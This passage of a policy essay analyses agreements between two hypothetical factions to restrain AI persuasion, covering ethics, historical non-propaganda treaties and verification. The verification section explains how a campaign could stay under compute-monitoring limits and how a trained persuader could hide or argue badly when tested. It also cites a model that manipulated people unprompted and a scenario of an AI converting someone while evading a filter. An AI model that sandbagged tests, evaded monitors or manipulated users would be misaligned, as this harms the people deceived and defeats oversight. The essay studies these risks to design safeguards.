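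Members who already have doubts lose the most, and A's leaders are least likely to consult them. A vote would not fully solve this. If 90 percent of A's members approved the agreement, that would show they were content not to hear from B's system, but it would be no reason to keep the other 10 percent from listening. Some people, such as monks, join a group partly to be shielded from outside influence, but they can make that choice for themselves.

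A better agreement would let each member opt out of the protection. B could keep its full case in a public library and let its assistant answer anyone from A who asked. Members would need to be able to ask in private, because Nora might not dare to ask if A's leaders could see it.

### Which clauses respect supports

Respect supports the truth clause most clearly. Lying to convert strangers is unlike the harmless lie Martin and Strudler describe, in which you invent a reason to get a friend to the airport so that he'll be surprised by his wife arriving home from Iraq. But the truth clause is too weak to satisfy respect by itself, since B could obey it and still leave out every fact that might put Nora off.

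The optimization clause deals with that problem more directly, because it stops B from selecting messages by whether they change people's values. Respect supports the clause for anyone who hasn't knowingly agreed to such messages. B could still use AI to make its case easier to understand. For example, it could test which explanation best helps A's members state both sides accurately, and use that one even if it converted fewer people.

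The invitation clause goes beyond what respect requires. B should not rush Nora and should stop writing to her if she asks, but it doesn't need an invitation to send her one honest, AI-translated letter. A and B might still adopt the clause as a precaution, because Nora can't easily tell how B's system chose what to send her.

Respect counts against the silence clause. The clause would stop B from treating A's members as people who can recognize a mistake, and would stop those members from hearing B's case even when they asked to. Leaders who wanted it would have to defend it as a bargain, and could fairly apply it only to members who had accepted it for themselves.

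## Whether the duty is reciprocal and whether restraint can be sold

If respect forbids lying to A's members, B owes them honesty before anyone signs anything. B's leaders may still ask whether they owe it after A has cheated, and why they should give it away when A might pay for it. The answers depend on where the duty comes from. It could take three forms:

- **Unconditional:** each side owes restraint whatever the other does.
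- **Reciprocal:** each side owes restraint only while the other complies.
- **Contractual:** neither side owes restraint until they agree to it.

### Where the duty could come from

Kant's ethics supports an unconditional duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* entry explains that duties of this kind, called natural duties, apply to people simply because they are moral agents. Christine Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) draws from Kant the test that an action wrongs people if they could not possibly agree to it. They can agree only if they know what is going on and have some power over it.

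Suppose a friend borrows money from you by falsely promising to repay it. If you believe the promise, you have no chance to agree to what is really happening. If you know the promise is false and hand over the money anyway, you are making a gift rather than accepting a false promise.

The same goes for a fake account run by B's AI system that poses as a disillusioned member of A. It can deceive Nora only if she doesn't know what it is. The test doesn't depend on how A's leaders have treated B's members. Korsgaard adds that people cannot forfeit their claim to respect as reasoners, even by reasoning badly or doing wrong.

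A reciprocal duty could come from fair play. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls developed this in 1964 into a duty of fair play, which applies to people who accept the benefits of a just and mutually beneficial scheme.

Suppose groups A and B have both refrained from using AI persuasion on each other for a year without signing an agreement. If B has welcomed A's restraint, it would be unfair for B to start a campaign while A is still holding back. But if A starts one, it loses its claim to B's restraint, because that claim depended on A's own.

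The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that if benefiting from a shared scheme obliged people to contribute to it, anyone could impose obligations on others just by doing them favors. In his example, your 364 neighbors set up a public address system and take turns broadcasting music and jokes, which you sometimes enjoy. Nozick thinks that when your turn comes after 138 days, you don't have to take it.

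In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) replies that the duty applies only to people who accept a benefit, not to everyone who receives one. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger, you have benefited without accepting anything. To accept a benefit, you must have wanted it, made some effort to get it, or at least not tried to avoid it.

By this standard, B has accepted A's restraint if it asked for a truce, but not if it publicly invited A to use AI persuasion against it. A third faction with no part in the truce would owe nothing merely because it benefited. Nozick also suggested that nobody should have to join a scheme whose burdens on them outweigh its benefits to them. That would excuse a small faction with good technology, which might do better without a truce.

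Rawls's requirement that the scheme be just could matter too, since a truce might fail it by stopping A's doubting members from hearing B's case even when they asked. Simmons sees no good reason for the requirement and thinks fair play has some force even within a criminal conspiracy.

The contractual view is closest to that of the philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from bargains between people pursuing their own goals. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) describes "constrained maximizers", who pass up some gains to keep fair terms with others who will do the same. They do better than people who always maximize, provided there are enough of them and they can usually recognize one another. The match isn't exact, because Gauthier bases morality on what rational people would agree to, whether or not they have actually agreed to it.

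On his blog Hands and Cities, Joe Carlsmith objects that Gauthier's theory makes people's moral protection depend on their power. Suppose Big and Little can each produce one happy day for himself or two for the other, but Big can also get three by burning Little alive. If Big is selfish, the theory gives him no reason not to burn Little. People who can't spot a liar are also unprotected, since a good enough con artist can cheat them and still get their cooperation. This objection is especially damaging for AI persuasion, because A would owe B's members less as its system got better at fooling them.

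A purely contractual view is hard to accept for deception, so the most plausible answer is a mixture. B owes Nora honesty unconditionally, because her leaders' conduct can't cancel her claim to it. Limits that go beyond what respect requires, such as the invitation clause or a cap on the number of messages, are reciprocal or contractual, so B would wrong nobody by exceeding them without an agreement or a working truce.

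### Who can complain

The philosopher Stephen Darwall, in *Bipolar Obligation*, ties moral obligation to accountability, which requires that someone have the standing to make demands. A related paper, *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, distinguishes two kinds of standing. Everyone has standing, as a member of the moral community, to hold a wrongdoer to account, but the person with a claim to better treatment also has personal authority, with rights that others usually lack.

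If B's system lies to Nora, she has her own complaint against B and could presumably choose to forgive it. A's leaders can object, as anyone can, but they can't forgive B on her behalf. If B had promised A not to lie to her, A's leaders also have a separate complaint about the broken promise. That entitles them to stop doing what they promised B, but not what they owe B's members as individuals.

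### What A may do after a breach

Suppose A discovers that B has been running thousands of fake accounts that pose as former members of A. Owen, an ordinary member of B, knew nothing about it. A could do the same to B, warn people like Owen, or only protect its own members.

Korsgaard's account of lying to wrongdoers may seem to allow A to use AI persuasion on a group that has used it on A. Kant held that you must not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside. Korsgaard thinks you may, because the murderer is counting on you not to know who he is and so is already deceiving you. She thinks you can resist his deception with a lie, just as you can resist force with force.

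This right depends on the wrongdoer's methods, not his aims, so A can't lie to B's leaders merely because it thinks remaking ecosystems would be a catastrophe. The right also covers only lies that counteract the deception. A could invent wavering members as decoys to occupy B's system, since that would deceive the people running the campaign and limit the damage. But Owen has deceived nobody. Converting him with lies wouldn't undo what happened to Nora, and it would use him as a tool to punish his leaders.

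Even the use of decoys is disputed. Korsgaard permits lying to the murderer under Kant's rule that you should act only on principles that everyone could follow. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the rule forbids even this lie. Korsgaard's argument would not apply if B openly left the agreement and campaigned under its own name, because B would no longer be deceiving anyone.

A can't justify wronging Owen by saying that it has to retaliate to help Nora. For Korsgaard, the duty to help others is a reason to lie to the murderer only because the lie is already permissible.

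A better argument for retaliation is that it deters cheating. If A rules out manipulating B's members, B may expect little punishment for breaking the agreement. But A could still keep B's deposit, stop any side payments and resume the honest persuasion it had agreed to give up, such as unsolicited letters. If most of A's advantage lay in manipulation, these penalties would be weaker than full retaliation, so the deposit would have to be larger.

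Some of B's members may have knowingly paid for the fake accounts. A can blame them publicly and refuse to deal with them. But an AI campaign against B's whole membership would also affect Owen. Manipulating even the guilty members as punishment also goes beyond resisting their deception.

Warning Owen is much easier to defend. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey in order to find people who deserve his money. You know what he is doing and could lie to qualify. Korsgaard can't show that this lie is forbidden, but thinks it would be better to tell him that you know. This openness is useless against a murderer, but it could work against B, whose campaign depends on secrecy. Warning Owen would also let him hold his own leaders to account.

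A could misuse the warning by tuning it to convert Owen, or by inventing a breach. To prevent this, the agreement could fix the warning's wording in advance and have an outside body send it. The agreement would also need to exempt the warning from the silence and invitation clauses, so that B's leaders couldn't use them to hide what they had done.

A can also protect its own members. It can block the fake accounts, tell Nora which ones she talked to and give her a record of the conversations. But if it blocked everything from B, it would impose the silence clause on her without asking. A also may not manipulate her to win her back. If she learns that her new friend was a machine and still thinks the suffering of wild animals matters, A has to argue with her honestly or let her go.

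Korsgaard compares rules for dealing with wrongdoers to Kant's laws of war, which let a country defend itself but keep peace as the goal. A's penalties should likewise end when B complies again, and should not make later trust between them impossible.

### Whether A can sell what it owes

Suppose nobody has cheated and A asks B for a side payment. If A already owes B's members honesty, it is unclear what B would be paying for.

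Contract law has a similar puzzle. In English and American law, a promise is usually binding only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration. Traditionally, doing what you already have a duty to do doesn't count as consideration. In the English case *Collins v Godefroy* (1831), a witness claimed that one of the parties had promised to pay him for attending a trial. He couldn't collect, because a court order already required him to attend.

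The contest model left out this problem. If A is three times as effective as B, A wants a payment of at least 6.25 on top of an even split. But suppose A's whole advantage comes from deception, and the two sides would be equally effective if both were honest. A would net only 25 in an honest contest, so it would accept an even split without any payment, and the 6.25 is in effect a payment for not lying.

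The price therefore depends on whether the baseline is what A would do without an agreement or what it would be entitled to do. If the two sides divide the gain from restraint equally, the first baseline gives A 75 and B 25, while the second gives them 50 each. If A already has a duty of restraint, the second result seems right, because otherwise A would profit from its willingness to do wrong.

B might still have good reasons to pay something. One is that B can't be sure A will do what it owes, and an agreement can add inspections, a deposit and a right to complain. English courts accepted a similar argument in *Williams v Roffey Bros*, where a building contractor promised a carpenter extra money to finish work he had already agreed to do. The court enforced the promise because the contractor gained a practical benefit and the carpenter had not pressured him into it.

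The price B pays for assurance should reflect what it costs A to provide, not what A could have gained by lying. If opening its records to inspectors costs A 2 units a round, B could reasonably pay 2. If both sides open their records, the costs may roughly cancel out. A may even owe B some assurance for free, just as the owner of a dangerous dog should be willing to show the neighbors that the gate locks.

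B could also pay for restraint that goes beyond A's duty. During a British coal strike in 1921, a mine's manager asked the police to station officers there, although the police thought a mobile force would be enough. The company agreed to pay but later refused. In *Glasbrook Brothers v Glamorgan County Council*, the House of Lords held the company to its promise because the police had done more than their duty required. Similarly, A is free to send Owen an honest letter that he didn't ask for, so A gives something up by promising not to send it.

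The principle of fair play may support paying for such concessions. Simmons argues that people should bear the burdens of a scheme in proportion to the benefits they receive. If A is better at honest persuasion, B gains more from a truce and may owe more than equal restraint.

A would be tempted to describe as much of its restraint as possible as optional. To limit this, the factions could write one list of things that each admits it owes the other without getting anything in return, and another of concessions they can trade. They would probably argue longest about which list should cover a true message that an AI picks from a million candidates because it works on a particular listener. Owen would also need a way to opt out of the deal if he wanted to read A's letters.

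An agreement can bind a faction that rejects the duty. If B judges actions only by their results, it may see a promise not to deceive as a real sacrifice, made at the expense of wild animals. A will think B owed this restraint all along, but they can still trade. A can pay without conceding that B had a right to the money, just as someone can pay a ransom without conceding that the kidnapper had a right to it.

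If group A is honest on principle but pays group B to be honest, it rewards B for having fewer scruples and gives every faction a reason to pretend that it would lie without payment. A would do better to offer B assurance of its honesty and limits on its honest persuasion, and to ask for the same in return.

### Telling trade from extortion

Someone could also build a manipulative AI system just to get paid for not using it. Forethought illustrates how threats differ from trades with an example in which Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. In an ordinary trade, neither side has reason to think the other's offer made the world worse.

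When B offers to drop a campaign, it matters whether B was entitled to run it and whether B would have run it with no hope of being paid to stop.

| What B offers to drop | B would do it anyway | B would do it only to get paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest letters to A's members | A fair trade | A nuisance that A should not reward |
| Fake accounts posing as A's former members | A charge for what B already owes | Extortion |

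A often can't tell what B would have done anyway, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. A can more easily look at B's methods. A rule against paying anyone to give up fake accounts would exclude both cases in the bottom row without A having to guess B's motives. It wouldn't stop B from threatening to send a flood of honest letters, but that threat is much less frightening.

Preventing such threats could be very important. Forethought calculates that if bad outcomes matter 100 times as much as good ones, using 1 percent of all resources to carry out the worst threats would make the future bad overall. Even if nobody carries out a threat, groups that refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources to groups that do.

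Gauthier tries to keep extortion out of the baseline for bargaining. He rejects two obvious baselines, the result of open competition and the "threat point", where each side does its worst. Under his "proviso", nobody may start with gains made by leaving other people worse off. Hands and Cities points out that without such a rule, the strong have a reason to exploit others as much as they can before bargaining begins.

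But the proviso works badly for rivals like A and B. Roughly, it counts A as making B worse off if B fares worse than it would have if the two had never interacted. It also lets A harm B if A must do so to avoid becoming worse off itself. Without B, A might have had all the influence, so A could claim that it was only avoiding a loss by manipulating B's members.

Hands and Cities illustrates a similar flaw with a story about two men on an island, where Big beats Little to make him grow food. If the island would have produced much more fruit with Big alone on it, the proviso may permit the beatings. A and B would do better to set their baseline by what respect permits each of them to do, rather than by what would happen if the other side didn't exist.

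Several terms could then reduce the incentive to build a persuader as a bargaining chip:

- **No payment for honesty:** neither side can charge for giving up deception or other methods that it has no right to use.
- **A fixed date:** any payment depends on how strong each side was at honest persuasion before talks began, so a system built later can't raise the price.
- **A ban on building:** neither side may develop or keep a system trained to manipulate the other's members, even if it never switches the system on.

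Each term has a drawback. The fixed date favors whichever side was ahead on that date and doesn't account for later improvements in honest persuasion. The ban on building would be hard to enforce, because a system trained for harmless purposes might also be good at manipulation.

The fixed date also conflicts with the earlier idea that whichever side falls behind should pay the other about 18 a round to keep it in the agreement. The leader would receive 18 and the other side would pay 18, so pulling ahead would be worth 36 a round, which is a strong incentive to build a better persuader. Counting only honest persuasion would remove the reward for learning to manipulate people, but both sides would still race to get better at honest persuasion. They could instead send the payment to a charity they both support, as Rebecca and Christopher did. That would weaken the incentive to race but also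 give the leader less reason to stay.

No set of terms is likely to stop every threat. Forethought notes that existing laws against blackmail and contracts made under duress still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests that it is hard to define which threats to prohibit.

A could also announce that it will never pay anyone to shelve a new persuasion system. If B believes this, it has no reason to build one for the money. But B could announce just as firmly that it will use its system unless A pays. Hands and Cities makes the same point about Big and Little, since each can commit to refusing the other's terms. If neither A nor B backs down, B will use its system on people like Nora. It would be safer for A and B to agree to rule out these payments before either has built anything to threaten the other with.

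## Earlier agreements between rivals not to win over each other's people

Several times in the past century, rivals have promised to stop trying to win over each other's people. The best-known examples range from a trade deal between Britain and Soviet Russia to a contract between two candidates for the US Senate. None involved AI, and A and B can't use a few hand-picked cases to estimate how likely their own agreement is to last. The cases are more useful for showing how such promises go wrong.

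### Britain and the Communist International

In March 1921 Britain became the first great power to sign a trade agreement with the Soviet government. The text, printed in the British Government's *Index to Treaty Series 1921* (1922), made trade conditional on each side promising not to conduct official propaganda abroad against the other's institutions. The Soviets promised in particular not to encourage the peoples of Asia to act against British interests, especially in India and Afghanistan. Britain made a similar promise about countries that had broken away from the Russian Empire. Helping or encouraging someone else's propaganda abroad also counted as a breach.

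If either side broke the terms, the other was free of the whole agreement as soon as it had given the offender a reasonable chance to explain or put things right.

Within six months of the agreement, Britain complained about the Communist International, or Third International, a Moscow-based organization of Communist parties that worked for world revolution. The German legal report by von Tabouillot (1935), *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung*, quotes the exchange. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, objected to speeches at the International's congress and wrote that the Soviet government could not disprove its close ties to the organization. The Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov replied that a rival body, the Second International, was based in Brussels and its leaders included the British politician Arthur Henderson, yet nobody held Belgium or Britain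 responsible for it. Britain answered that the Third International's leaders included Lenin and Trotsky and that the Russian government paid for much of its work.

The threat to trade may have had some effect. Britain noticed a slight reduction in Soviet activity in Asia after this exchange and attributed it to Moscow's fear of losing the agreement. By 1923 Britain believed the activity had resumed, and Curzon sent Moscow a memorandum with a ten-day deadline. The memorandum appears in the British Government's *Correspondence between His Majesty's Government and the Soviet Government* (1923).

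Much of Curzon's evidence came from intercepted messages between Moscow and its envoys. In one, the envoy in Kabul seemed to be arranging to send 3,000 roubles and ten boxes of cartridges to Waziristan, on the Indian frontier. Curzon also alleged that, at a congress of the International, the Soviet finance commissar had helped allot £80,000 to the British Communist Party and £120,000 to the Indian one.

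In the British Government's *Reply of Soviet Government to His Majesty's Government* (1923), the Soviet government dismissed the quotations about Persia as inventions. It attributed the cartridges to someone unconnected with the government, whom it declined to name out of courtesy. It said that it too had intercepted documents, about British agents in the Caucasus and Central Asia, but had not based protests on them because such documents are always suspect. It proposed a conference, but Time reported that Britain refused to hold one on the truth of the charges.

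Moscow still gave way. *Curzon's Ultimatum and Its Impact on the USSR Policy Towards Poland* describes concessions on every demand except the recall of the envoys to Persia and Afghanistan, and Moscow had recalled both by 1925. Soviet leaders feared a foreign invasion and badly wanted to keep the agreement. Their reply, as quoted in The Spectator (1923), called a break in trade relations "a political disaster". But Curzon's memorandum also covered seized fishing boats and compensation for mistreated Britons, and Moscow's clearest concessions were on those points. The release of a trawler is much easier to verify than an end to payments to agitators.

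The new promise was no easier to enforce than the old one. When a member of Parliament asked about guarantees, a Foreign Office minister replied that he knew of none that would be effective, according to Hansard (1923), the record of parliamentary debates. Britain had also promised to report future breaches at once instead of letting them pile up. But in July 1925 Austen Chamberlain, by then foreign secretary, told the Soviet envoy that he was not satisfied with Soviet compliance and gave no details, which left the Soviets with no specific charge to answer. He told Parliament he had not thought it necessary to give any, Hansard (1925) records.

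In May 1927 British police raided the Soviet trade delegation in London, looking for documents allegedly stolen from the War Office, and Britain then broke off relations. According to the University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927*, the raid breached the trade agreement, which gave official trade agents diplomatic immunity. Hansard shows that the opposition in Parliament had wanted a committee to examine the documents before Britain acted.

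Two years later the countries restored relations and renewed the promise, still without agreeing on whether it covered the International. Britain announced that it did and assumed that Moscow would agree. In October 1930 the foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, had to admit that this assumption was wrong, von Tabouillot reports. Litvinov had used Henderson as an example in 1921.

### Roosevelt and Litvinov

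When the United States recognized the Soviet Union on November 16, 1933, it tried to settle the question of propaganda in writing. In Roosevelt and Litvinov (1933), *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov*, the Soviet government promised that no propaganda aimed at changing the American political or social order by force would come from any organization that it controlled, directly or indirectly, or helped to fund. It also promised not to allow any group with that aim on its territory, even one it did not control.

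President Roosevelt made the same promises in return, but only as far as the Constitution and American law allowed. The letters set no penalty for breaking these promises. They left room for peaceful argument in favor of communism, although a vaguer ban on acts that might harm American "tranquillity" could have covered almost anything.

In August 1934 the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)* listed several breaches of the promise, drawing largely on the International's own publications. American Communist leaders had taken part in the International's meetings in Moscow within weeks of the promise, and the International had radioed instructions to their newspaper, which printed them.

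In July 1935 the American ambassador, William Bullitt, warned Litvinov about the Third International's coming congress. Bullitt reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* that Litvinov grinned and said, "You know more about the Third International than I do", and added that Stalin hadn't heard about the congress either.

The congress went ahead, and on August 25 Bullitt delivered a formal protest. He reported that the deputy foreign commissar, before reading it, told him Moscow would reject it if it concerned the congress. Two days later the Soviet government replied that it had never accepted any obligation regarding the International. The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, said publicly that the promise plainly covered the International. Hull seems to have been right, because the last part of the promise applied to any revolutionary group on Soviet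 soil, whoever ran it. Moscow had a stronger case that the congress had done little harm. Bullitt found no important reference to the United States in the congress's published resolutions, although one set out a program for world revolution.

The American note had warned of "the most serious consequences", but few followed. The United States cut its embassy staff but did not plan to break off relations, according to a news cable in Papers Past's *Soviet Reply*. Neither government was likely to take the dispute to court. *Concerning a Russian Pledge* (1935) points out that the Soviets wouldn't want a public examination of their ties to the International, while the Americans might doubt that a ruling would change anything.

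Curzon got concessions from Moscow while the Americans got none, even though the American agreement covered proxies far more clearly and the American evidence was public. The most likely reason is that Curzon threatened to take away something specific that Moscow wanted, at a time when Moscow feared war.

### Loudspeakers and leaflets in Korea

For decades, North and South Korea broadcast propaganda across their border through loudspeakers. In the Panmunjom Declaration of April 2018, they agreed to stop the broadcasts and the distribution of leaflets in the border area from May 1, and to dismantle the equipment, according to the text from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The declaration set no penalty for starting again. The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) records that both sides took down their loudspeakers.

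Loudspeaker broadcasts are among the easiest kinds of persuasion to monitor, since the people they target can hear them. Leaflets caused more trouble. Activists in the South, many of them defectors from the North, kept sending them over the border by balloon. In June 2020 North Korea responded by blowing up the two governments' joint liaison office. South Korea banned the launches that December, but its Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2023 because it restricted free speech too severely.

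The wider improvement in relations was also ending. Wikipedia's *Panmunjom Declaration* says that North Korea suspended the 2018 agreement in November 2023 and that South Korea followed on June 4, 2024. The suspended agreement was a separate military one from September 2018, which covered matters such as exercises near the border. By then North Korea was sending balloons full of trash south in response to the leaflets, and South Korea resumed its broadcasts within days of suspending the agreement.

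In June 2025 South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, turned off the loudspeakers without waiting for a deal. North Korea stopped its own noise broadcasts soon afterward. In August South Korea removed its loudspeakers and reported that the North was removing some too, but Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, denied this. Later that year South Korean lawmakers passed new limits on balloon launches. Either side could presumably end the pause on its own, since South Korea began it without an agreement.

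### Converts and campaign advertisements

The churches' agreement came closest to the one A and B are considering, because it was about people's deepest beliefs. Eastern Catholic churches use rites like those of the Orthodox but accept the pope's authority. After the fall of communism, they began operating openly again in Ukraine and Romania, and the Orthodox accused them of taking believers and buildings. In June 1993 a joint commission of Catholic and Orthodox representatives met at Balamand in Lebanon and rejected the old practice of bringing Orthodox communities under the pope's authority. Catholic pastoral work would no longer aim to convert the Orthodox, though individuals would remain free to choose either church without outside pressure.

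The commission justified this by describing the Catholic and Orthodox churches as sister churches, which meant that Orthodox believers did not need to become Catholic to be saved. B would find it much harder to say something similar about A, because B thinks A's values leave wild animals to suffer.

The commission could not bind either side and set no penalty for a breach. Several Orthodox churches had sent no representatives, and critics on both sides rejected the statement. Even with a shared principle, the churches disagreed about what counted as a breach. In 2002 the Vatican created four full dioceses in Russia. Leaders of the Russian Orthodox Church saw this as an attempt to win converts. The Vatican said it was looking after Catholics who already lived there, and outsiders could not tell its purpose from the dioceses alone.

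In their People's Pledge of January 2012, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group ran a television, radio or internet advertisement that helped one of them, that candidate's campaign would give half the advertisement's cost to a charity of the other's choice. This applied whether or not the candidate had asked for the advertisement or wanted it. According to Sitaraman's study, Brown's campaign paid when outside groups ran advertisements that helped him, and the pledge then largely kept such groups off the air.

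The pledge was easier to keep than the other agreements because it lasted less than a year and each candidate could embarrass the other in front of voters for failing to pay. It also didn't cover mail or telephone calls, so outside groups could still use those to help.

### What the agreements have in common

The table compares the five agreements on the points that matter most to A and B.

| Agreement | Was a breach visible? | Could proxies do it? | Was the penalty automatic? | Did the parties think restraint right? |
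| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain and Soviet Russia, 1921 | Speeches were; secret payments were not | Yes | No, Britain had to choose to end trade | Little sign of it |
| Roosevelt and Litvinov, 1933 | Mostly | Yes, though the text covered them | No penalty | They said they believed in non-interference |
| Korea, 2018 | Yes | Yes, by balloon | No penalty | Little sign of it |
| Balamand, 1993 | New dioceses were; their purpose was not | Yes, through local clergy | No penalty | Yes, though some churches objected |
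| People's Pledge, 2012 | Yes | Yes, but the candidate paid | Yes, by a set formula | Partly |

Proxies were a problem in every case, and careful wording did not solve it. The Soviet promise of 1933 covered them about as fully as a text can, but Moscow denied that it applied. The People's Pledge worked better because it applied whenever an outside group had helped a candidate, without requiring proof that the candidate controlled the group.

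The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in, because governments rarely admit to keeping a promise only for advantage. Trotsky came close in June 1923, when he described the Soviet undertaking as a promise to do nothing worse to Britain than Britain did to the Soviets (*The International Situation and the Red Army*, Marxists Internet Archive). This is a modus vivendi, and it gives each side a reason to look for breaches by the other. When Washington protested in 1935, the Soviet ambassador complained about anti-Soviet propaganda in America. Such complaints may be sincere, but they also give a government a convenient excuse for its own breaches.

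A shared principle may not be enough to make restraint last. Balamand is the only clear example of an agreement based on one, and it didn't stop the churches from quarreling. Churches can sincerely believe that poaching members is wrong and still disagree about whether a new diocese counts as poaching.

### What carries over to AI persuasion

A and B could copy the main idea of the People's Pledge and make each faction pay a penalty for any AI campaign that helps it, whoever runs the campaign. B would then have a reason to restrain its own supporters, and A wouldn't have to prove that B's leaders ordered the campaign. The Pledge's penalty of half the advertisement's price is substantial for television, but the same formula might yield almost nothing for a campaign run through an assistant that A's members already use. The payment should instead depend on how many people the campaign reached,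 or be a large fixed sum.

Cheap messages also make it easier to frame a rival. If a Warren supporter had bought an advertisement praising Brown to make him pay, the supporter would have spent twice as much as Brown and also helped him on television. A third faction, C, could spend very little on a clumsy AI campaign in B's name and make B pay for it. B should therefore be able to avoid payment by showing that someone else staged the campaign, although this brings back some of the arguments about responsibility that the formula was meant to prevent.

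The Korean agreement depended on everyone near a loudspeaker hearing the same broadcast, which isn't true of AI persuasion. Nora might have a long private conversation with B's system that nobody else sees. Even if she shared it, it could look like an honest answer to her question, and A would need thousands of other conversations to find a pattern. A would be in the position of the Orthodox leaders in 2002, who could see a diocese but had to guess its purpose. Taking down equipment would also be weaker evidence of compliance, because B could delete its persuasion system in front of A's inspectors and keep a copy.

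A would then have to rely on leaks, members' reports or technical checks, and using such evidence can reveal how A got it. When Curzon quoted the Soviet telegrams, he showed Moscow that Britain was reading them. If A publishes proof of a secret campaign, it may likewise teach B how to hide the next one. B can also say the proof is fake, as Moscow did, and this would be more believable now that AI can produce a convincing transcript in seconds. A neutral body that both sides trusted, which Britain and the Soviet Union never had, could examine the evidence in private.

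The 1921 agreement gave the accused side a chance to explain or correct a breach, and that is worth keeping. Chamberlain would have prevented some pointless anger by telling the Soviet envoy what the charges were. For A and B, though, the accused side should have to suspend the disputed campaign while it prepares its answer. A week's delay over a speech in Moscow did little harm, but an AI system could talk to every member of A in that time.

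Britain's penalty, ending the whole agreement, was effective as a threat, but it would also have hurt British trade, so it was a poor response to one speech or one payment. For nearly six years Britain mostly complained, and then it broke off relations. A and B would do better with small automatic payments for small breaches, and could reserve ending the agreement for a deliberate attempt to convert large numbers of people.

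Free speech may limit what the factions can promise. Roosevelt could not promise to silence American critics of the Soviet Union, and South Korea's court would not let its government silence the balloon activists. Paper and balloons limited what those activists could do, but with a capable AI system, a few of B's members acting on their own might run a campaign as large as B's official one. B can't fairly promise that they will keep quiet, but it can promise not to lend them its AI system, its money or its data on A's members. The 1921 agreement had a similar rule against assisting other people's propaganda.

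## Whether compliance can be checked

Neither A nor B is likely to take the other's word that it has stopped using AI persuasion. An inspector working for A could look at what B's AI system can do, what B tells it to do, what messages it sends, and how it affects A's members.

### The system's capability

Inspecting capability means finding out whether B has a system that could convert A's members, even if B has never switched it on. Inspectors would read B's training records and test its models on volunteers. If the agreement bans building manipulative persuaders, a system that B had trained by rewarding conversions would itself be a breach.

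The best-developed plans for this kind of inspection concern computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to work on AI far smarter than humans. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

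A persuasion campaign needs much less computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Retraining a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of persuasive dialogue would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than half a percent of the monitoring threshold. Running the model also takes little computation. If a conversation involves 10,000 tokens and the chips run at a tenth of their top speed, 16 chips could run a million conversations in about ten days. B could therefore talk to all of A's members while staying under all these limits.

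B might not need to train anything, because commercially available models already beat elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. An inspection would mostly confirm that B has a very good persuader, as does anyone else with access to a leading model. If B did train a special system, it could hide that system among its ordinary ones or train it to argue badly whenever it seemed to be being tested.

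A and B can borrow the measures in these plans that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection and the right to demand an inspection at short notice. A dozen of B's engineers would probably know about a secret campaign even if counting chips didn't reveal it.

The privacy risk of inspecting capability falls mainly on B as an organization. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, and in this case A could learn from such a leak how to build the system it wants to ban.

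### The instructions

B's instructions include the prompts it writes for its AI, its campaign goals and its lists of people to reach. They are the best evidence of what B intended. For example, an order to find and exploit what makes A's members feel guilty would settle most arguments about whether B had cheated on purpose.

B can avoid writing such an order. It could tell the system to maximize attendance at meetings, give staff the real instructions aloud, or train the goal into the system so that no prompt mentions it. The system might also manipulate people without being told to, as the model that Akbulut and colleagues tested sometimes did. Records with no such order would therefore suggest that B's leaders meant no harm, but A's members might still have been harmed.

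B's files would also reveal its strategy, its donors and its supporters' personal details. To limit this, B could keep its own logs and send a neutral body a daily fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone later changed a word. B would open the logs only when A made a specific charge. The fingerprint would prove that B hadn't edited its records, but not that B had recorded everything, so this check would miss a second system that kept no logs.

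### The messages

A saved conversation can prove that B's system lied, posed as a former member of A, or wrote to someone who hadn't asked to hear from it. It is much harder to prove that a friendly, truthful conversation was part of a campaign.

Christiano debated this problem with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, in online comments on Christiano's story about AI going wrong. In the future Christiano imagines, people ignore most messages from strangers and have their own AI systems read the rest first and report what each seems designed to do. Senders may have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so an attack costs them something even if the defender only notices it afterward.

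Christiano's case for these filters depends on the two sides having similarly capable AIs. Suppose B's AI can predict that a message will win Nora over for a reason she wouldn't endorse if she understood it. If A's AI is about as capable, it can predict this too and warn her. If the message relies on a false claim, A's AI can explain the error. If it contains a threat, A's AI can help her respond to threats in the way she thinks best.

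Dai imagined a more patient attacker that tells its AI to talk with Christiano for as long as it takes to convert him to some ideology and get him to spread it to his friends, while avoiding anything his filter would flag. Dai asked how the filter could distinguish this from a normal conversation about right and wrong, and what the filter would say to Christiano.

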